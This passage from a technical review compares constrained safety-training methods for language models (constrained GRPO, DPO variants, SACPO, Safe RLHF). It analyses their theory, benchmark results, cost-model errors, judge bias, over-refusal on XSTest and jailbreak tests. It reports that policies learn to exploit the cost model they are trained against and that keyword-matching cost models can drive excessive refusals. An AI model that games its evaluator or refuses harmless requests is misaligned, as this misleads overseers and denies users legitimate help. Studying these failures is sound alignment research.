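GRPO extends the idea to a larger group of responses. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

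A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

A constraint adds a second score, and it matters whether developers combine the two scores before or after this normalisation. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, argue for normalising first. Suppose a group of four responses has rewards of 8, 4, 4 and 0, and only the first response breaks a rule, so the costs are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Suppose also that the multiplier has risen until cost has a weight of 0.8 and reward a weight of 0.2.

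| Response | Reward | Cost | Advantage, combine first | Advantage, normalise first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.58 | −1.10 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | 0.18 |

When we combine the reward and cost scores before normalising them, training encourages the response that breaks the rule, because rewards vary much more than costs. Normalising each score first puts both on the same scale, so a weight of 0.8 on cost makes it dominate. It also stops a change in one multiplier from rescaling the rest of the update through the shared standard deviation.

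Normalising first does not follow the original Lagrangian exactly, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. Each group has its own standard deviations, so the weight of harm relative to reward differs from prompt to prompt, whereas the theory calls for a single weight. In a group of eight, a single violation gets a normalised cost of 2.6, but if all eight responses break the rule, every normalised cost is zero and provides no training signal for avoiding the violation.

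Their costs are also 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of responses that break the rule, so developers can set a limit of 0.01 to allow one violation in a hundred, rather than requiring every response to be safe. No response can score below 0, so an especially safe response offsets a harmful one no more than any other safe response does.

Girgis and colleagues tested three kinds of task. In a small grid world, results varied less across five random seeds when they normalised first. In simulated driving with a 3-billion-parameter model, normalising first scored 0.774 overall on ordinary scenes, compared with 0.743 for combining first and 0.737 for PPO-Lagrangian. On harder synthetic scenes, PPO-Lagrangian scored higher, 0.536 to 0.516.

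The language task was school mathematics. Qwen2.5 models had to keep their answers short, subject to constraints on correctness and format. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model size | PPO-Lagrangian | GRPO, combine first | GRPO, normalise first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 64.2% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 89.1% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

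At 7 billion parameters, GRPO with normalised scores, which uses no critic, matched PPO-Lagrangian on correctness and wrote shorter answers, averaging 257 tokens compared with 328. GRPO's larger gains on the smaller models may partly reflect poor PPO runs. For example, the 3-billion-parameter PPO model wrote 753 tokens per answer, more than twice as many as the GRPO version, although the aim was to be brief.

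Removing the critics doesn't speed up sampling. Developers can keep the total number of responses the same by using fewer prompts, for example 64 prompts with eight responses each instead of 512 prompts with one, but each batch is then less varied. They still have to score every response for reward and cost and choose the multiplier's learning rate.

The mathematics and driving tests also used rules that a program can check, so the policy had no learned cost model to exploit. HC-RLHF's experiments are closer to the original problem because they use learned scores for harmful text, but the largest models tested have about 3 billion parameters.

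## Whether the alternatives keep models within the safety limit

Cheaper training isn't worthwhile if the finished model exceeds the safety limit. PPO-Lagrangian measures the average harm of the model's new responses throughout training. With most DPO-style methods, developers train on stored preference pairs and measure harm only at the end. They therefore rely more on the theory that the right preference loss leads to the same policy as constrained RLHF.

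### When DPO and RLHF agree

Write δ for the log-odds with which a policy gives the preferred response rather than the rejected one. The closed-form optimum for RLHF implies

δ* = δ_ref + Δr/β

where δ_ref is the reference model's log-odds and Δr is the reward gap between the two responses. If δ_ref is below −Δr/β, δ* is negative too. This is the earlier limit on how strongly the reference model may favour the rejected response, and Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF share an objective if and only if every pair in the data stays within it.

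Suppose the rejected response is harmful and the reference model produces it 20 times as often as the safe one. Suppose also that the reward gap is 2 and β = 1.

| Policy | Odds of harmful to safe response | DPO loss | Strength of the push towards the safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Ideal RLHF policy | 2.7 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Even odds | 1 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

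At the RLHF optimum, the DPO loss has fallen by more than 80%, but the policy still gives the harmful response 73% of the time. A developer who watched only the loss would think training had gone well. The push towards the safe response has also weakened by this point, so a DPO run can stall before the safe response is as likely as the harmful one.

The failure is real, but the "only if" half of the theorem doesn't follow from its proof. The proof uses labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model to show that DPO and RLHF agree. The safe response then wins 88% of the time, and the DPO loss is lowest exactly at the RLHF optimum. But to show that they disagree, the proof uses a pair whose winner never changes, so widening the gap between the two responses always lowers the loss, even with a well-behaved reference model. This disagreement comes from treating uncertain preferences as certain, as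 Constrained DPO also does. With random labels and enough data, DPO and RLHF agree, even when the policy they agree on is mostly harmful.

This matters because a safety limit is absolute, while a preference loss only moves the policy relative to its reference model. If the two responses have costs of 1 and −1, the ideal policy in the table has an expected cost of 0.46. Methods that measure this cost can raise λ to lower it, but SACPO doesn't measure it.

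Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs did not meet their condition when the reference model was Llama 3 8B Instruct and β was 0.1. The log-odds compare the probabilities of whole responses, and a longer response usually has a lower probability because it has more tokens. The log-odds had a standard deviation of about 47, while the reward term Δr/β averaged 0.20, which is far too small to change the sign for most pairs, so a figure near half is unsurprising.

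That average also implies a reward gap of only 0.02, at which the Bradley-Terry model predicts a preference of 50.5% to 49.5%. The reward scores were probably not on the scale the theory assumes. Rescaling them would help only partly. If the log-odds follow a bell curve, even a reward gap of 2 for every pair would leave about 30% of pairs in violation.

The same researchers then deliberately made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They trained on the remaining pairs with DPO and with their own method, which adds a margin to the DPO loss. On AlpacaEval 2, after correction for response length, the DPO models won 15% to 17% of comparisons and the models trained with the margin won 24% to 28%. So the margin helped when the reference model was bad, but AlpacaEval 2 tests ordinary chat answers and doesn't measure harm.

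### Responses missing from the data

A DPO loss depends only on the relative odds of responses that appear together in a pair. The earlier example has a full answer with a cost of 1 and a refusal with a cost of −1. If we add a disguised harmful answer that also has a cost of 1 but appears in no stored pair, these three policies have the same loss.

| Full answer | Refusal | Disguised harmful answer | Expected cost |
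|---|---|---|---|
| 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With the last policy, a PPO run would sample the disguised answer nine times out of ten. If the cost model scored it as harmful, training would make it rarer. DPO has no equivalent correction. A real network generalises from the pairs it was trained on, so the probability of an unseen response would drift less freely than in this example, but the loss itself does not prevent this drift.

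Yang and colleagues cite two papers from 2024 that provide some evidence of such drift. One found that DPO often leaves even the preferred responses with almost no probability, so the probability must have shifted to other responses. The other found that the reward implied by a DPO policy generalises much worse to unfamiliar data than a separate reward model does.

The safety guarantee for SACPO weakens quickly when data are missing. Wachi and colleagues bound the violation of the limit by an expression that contains exp(2Γ/β). Γ combines the uncertainty about the scores of the ideal policy's responses with the error in λ. At β = 0.1, a Γ of 0.1 multiplies the bound by about 7, and a Γ of 0.5 multiplies it by about 22,000. The theorem also assumes that the trained policy already meets the limit according to an estimated safety score, but SACPO doesn't build a safety model to check this.

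The difficulty for one-shot methods is a different assumption, that the truly best policy also meets the limit according to the estimated cost model. Huang and colleagues' guarantee requires this, but Wei and colleagues object that it is hard to verify. A cost model that is too strict could break the assumption by scoring the best policy as over the limit.

Wei and colleagues also designed a version of PD-DPO whose guarantee doesn't depend on what the stored data cover. It collects new preference labels during training and adds a bonus that steers the policy towards responses the data cover poorly. However, this brings back sampling during training and adds new labelling, which are among the main kinds of work that DPO-style methods were supposed to avoid.

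### Which Safe RLHF model the papers used

The papers on the best-known RL-free methods all claim a better balance of helpfulness and safety than Safe RLHF. They base this on comparisons with the models Dai and colleagues released, not on new runs of Safe RLHF.

| New method | Safe RLHF model in the comparison | Who judged safety |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained DPO | Released Beaver-v1 | Published reward and cost models |
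| MoCAN and PECAN | Released Beaver-v1 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| SACPO | Released Beaver-v1, v2 and v3 | GPT-4 |
| RePO, Alpaca-7B | Released model | Published cost model and GPT-4 |
| RePO, Llama 3.2 3B | Retrained | Published cost model and GPT-4 |
| HC-RLHF, Llama 3.2 3B | Retrained | GPT-4 |
| CS-RLHF, test of each component | Retrained | People |

Using a released model as the baseline means that nobody can blame a poor result on a careless rerun, because the model's own developers tuned it. But each Beaver model represents a single setting of Safe RLHF, whereas Wachi and colleagues tried a wide range of safety weights and plotted the results as a curve, and Huang and colleagues did much the same. A curve that passes above one point shows that this particular model could be better, but to show that the method is worse, they would have to train Safe RLHF with several limits and plot a second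 curve.

The training data were reasonably well matched for SACPO and MoCAN, which both used the published Safe RLHF dataset of about 30,000 pairs. Wachi and colleagues say they trained SACPO under the same conditions as Beaver-v1 and with less and poorer data than v2 and v3, which makes its win over the later models more impressive. Constrained DPO is the weakest match because it started from a newer base model. Constrained DPO and MoCAN also trained only small adapters, so full training might give different results for both.

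Wachi and colleagues used small test sets, with 83 provocative prompts for safety and 129 harmless ones for helpfulness. With 83 prompts, a win rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the safety test could miss a moderate difference between two good methods.

The researchers had a good reason to use separate prompts for helpfulness and safety, though. In early tests, GPT-4 judged both on the provocative prompts, and it gave Beaver-v2 and a safety-trained DPO model higher helpfulness ratings than the researchers did, perhaps because a good refusal of a dangerous request can look helpful. The Safe RLHF paper used the same prompts for both judgments, so its helpfulness gains may not carry over to everyday requests.

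Win rates also don't test whether a model stays within the safety limit. A model can beat Beaver-v1 on safety and still exceed the limit its developer set, or stay needlessly far below it. MoCAN's comparison of predicted and measured safety is a proper test of this, but Huang and colleagues left PECAN out because it has no score models.

They also point out that Constrained DPO's update wrongly allows λ to fall below zero. In the two-response example, the best unconstrained policy has a cost of 0.76. With a limit of 0.9, the right λ is 0, but an update without a floor would lower λ to −0.47 and train the model to be more harmful until its cost reached 0.9. This doesn't matter when the limit is strict enough that the right λ is positive, as in the run that Liu and colleagues plotted.

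SACPO's experiments also suggest that training can miss the ideal policy. In theory, the order of the two training steps shouldn't matter. Wachi and colleagues found that it usually made little difference, but with a strong safety weight, the two orders produced noticeably different models. Replacing DPO with KTO in the safety step made the results much worse, and they couldn't establish why. Because the trained model can depend on choices that should be irrelevant, a proof that the ideal policy stays within the safety limit doesn't guarantee that the trained model will.

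### How the judge changes the ranking

Several groups have compared Safe RLHF and SACPO, with conflicting results. The human result in this table is indirect because Pandit and colleagues compared each method with CS-RLHF rather than comparing the two directly.

| Comparison | Judge | Safer method |
|---|---|---|
| Wachi and colleagues, Alpaca-7B | GPT-4 | SACPO |
| Peng and colleagues, Alpaca-7B | Cost model | Safe RLHF, 90.6% to 80.7% safe |
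| Peng and colleagues, Alpaca-7B | GPT-4 | SACPO, 59.5% to 51.2% safe |
| Pandit and colleagues | People | SACPO, by about 53 Elo points |
| Peng and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | Cost model | Safe RLHF, 76.7% to 53.7% safe |
| Peng and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-4 | Safe RLHF, 45.9% to 25.0% safe |

On Alpaca-7B, the cost model is the only judge that prefers Safe RLHF. This is probably because Safe RLHF trains its policy against a similar cost model, so the policy learns to produce responses that such a model scores well, including those it scores well by mistake. SACPO doesn't use a cost model in training. Comparisons that use the published cost model therefore probably favour methods trained against it.

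On the Elo scale, the human win rates against CS-RLHF imply that SACPO would beat Safe RLHF about 58% of the time on harmlessness but lose to it about 56% of the time on helpfulness. People therefore saw a trade-off between the two methods, whereas GPT-4 preferred SACPO on both counts in tests by SACPO's developers.

The results on Llama 3.2 3B favour reinforcement learning the most. Peng and colleagues trained the model themselves with both Safe RLHF and SACPO, and both judges found the Safe RLHF version much safer. Either SACPO works less well on this model or its settings needed more adjustment. Wei and colleagues also got poor results when they reran SACPO on Llama 3 8B, but they used larger batches for SACPO than for their own method.

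Every comparison in the table comes from a group proposing its own method, and such a group has more reason to tune that method than the ones it hopes to beat. In a fairer test, a team with no method of its own would train every method from the same model, on the same pairs, with the same number of tuning runs and several random seeds.

### Errors in the cost model

Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model scores responses on alarming words rather than on meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the reply recommends calling a locksmith. The cost model scores that reply as unsafe, and does the same for a refusal that calls social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

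In a test on 1,000 labelled examples from the Safe RLHF project, the cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. A classifier trained for this test on the same project's data caught 526 of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged only 22 safe ones.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. By these numbers, the cost model puts 57.8% of responses on the correct side of zero, whereas Dai and colleagues reported 95.62% in their first round and about 85% later. Pandit and colleagues also found that the cost model accepted only 9.4% of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, while Peng and colleagues found that it accepted 90.6%. Different prompts might explain the gap in acceptance rates but not the gap in accuracy, because both groups measured accuracy on the project's own data. A different model version, input format or cut-off could explain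 the accuracy gap. The 91% error rate on safe responses needs an independent check before anyone treats it as a property of the cost model.

A cost model could give harmless responses high scores because it is matching keywords or because it is too strict. Replacing an alarming word with a neutral one and scoring the response again would help to distinguish these explanations.

Pandit and colleagues also offer a less convincing mathematical reason for the errors. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels. They calculate that when a safe response is ranked slightly more harmful than another with a cost of −0.9, the comparisons can push the first response's cost up to about 0.1, which wrongly classes it as unsafe because it is above zero. But in Safe RLHF's loss, every comparison comes with the safety labels of both responses, so the labels count as often as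 the comparisons. With equal counts, the same calculation gives a cost of −0.45, which correctly classes the response as safe.

Whatever their cause, errors in the cost model reach some RL-free methods through their training labels.

| Method | Source of harm judgments in training | Exposed to cost-model errors |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained DPO | Cost model relabels the pairs | Yes |
| MoCAN | Cost model sets λ and relabels the pairs | Yes |
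| PECAN | Safety rankings in the dataset | No |
| SACPO | Safety rankings in the dataset | No |
| PD-DPO | Safety rankings, plus safety labels if λ adapts | No |
| SafeDPO | Safety labels in the dataset | No |

SafeDPO needs only a safe-or-unsafe label for each response to reorder preference pairs, although Wei and colleagues describe it as using trained score models. It would be exposed to the cost model's errors if a developer used that model to produce the labels. The other methods that normally avoid these errors also become exposed to them when developers use the cost model to choose λ or to pick the best of several trained models.

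If the cost model scores every response to a prompt 3 points too high, the error cancels when training compares two of those responses. It also cancels in MoCAN's limit, because Huang and colleagues set that limit as an improvement over the reference model. An error caused by the wording of one response doesn't cancel. Suppose the refusal in the two-response example mentions danger, and the cost model therefore gives it a cost of 1 instead of −1. The refusal now has the same cost as the harmful full answer and 2 points less reward, so r − λc ranks the full answer first at every safety weight λ.

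PPO-Lagrangian can make the same mistake, but because it keeps sampling, it may generate a refusal without the alarming word. That refusal would get a low cost, so training would favour it. The policy would then refuse correctly, but only because it had learned to avoid the word, not because it had learned to avoid harm.

### Refusals and jailbreak prompts

A cost model that flagged nearly every safe response would probably produce a policy that refuses too much. XSTest measures excessive refusal with 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and it also includes 200 harmful prompts. Pandit and colleagues had people check the responses.

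| Model | Harmless prompts handled correctly | Harmful prompts refused correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 221 of 250 | 179 of 200 |
| CS-RLHF | 225 of 250 | 191 of 200 |

Safe RLHF handled 88% of the harmless prompts correctly, four fewer than CS-RLHF, so its over-refusal was modest. This is another reason to doubt that its cost model was as strict during training as in the later test.

The same paper uses XSTest to score the cost models. On a scale from 0 to 1, Safe RLHF's cost model scores 0.07 on Safe RLHF's responses, and the CS-RLHF classifier scores 0.91. These scores exaggerate the difference in quality. They appear to count how often a cost model accepts a response as an appropriate answer or refusal. If they instead counted how often it caught harmful cases, Safe RLHF's cost model, which flagged almost everything, would have caught far more than 14 of the 200. A classifier that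 accepted every response would therefore appear to score 1. The CS-RLHF classifier scores slightly higher than the human judges, whose verdicts score 0.89.

On 120 new jailbreak prompts, Safe RLHF gave 98 unsafe responses and CS-RLHF gave 14. But CS-RLHF's own cost model judged the responses, so the result has the same bias as judging Safe RLHF with the cost model it trained against. The labelling rule is also strict, counting a response as unsafe if it contains information that could help someone cause harm, whatever the user's purpose.

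A smaller test with a human expert supports the direction of the result. Pandit and colleagues generated ten responses to each of 80 prompts and used the reward and cost scores to choose the best one for each prompt. The expert judged 76 of CS-RLHF's chosen responses safe, compared with 49 of Safe RLHF's. Both policies were trained with PPO, so reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee resistance to jailbreaks.

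In the human comparison, which included jailbreak prompts, SACPO and P-SACPO, which train on stored human rankings, produced models about as harmless as CS-RLHF, which uses PPO and a purpose-built cost model. CS-RLHF beat SACPO on harmlessness 554 times, lost 509 times and tied 109 times, a difference small enough to be chance. Against P-SACPO, which averages the weights of two models, it tied in 948 of 1,172 comparisons. People found both SACPO and P-SACPO less helpful than CS-RLHF.

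But the researchers fixed these prompts in advance, whereas Dai and colleagues wrote new attacks before each later round of training. A model that resists a fixed list of jailbreaks may still comply when a person rewords the request after every refusal.
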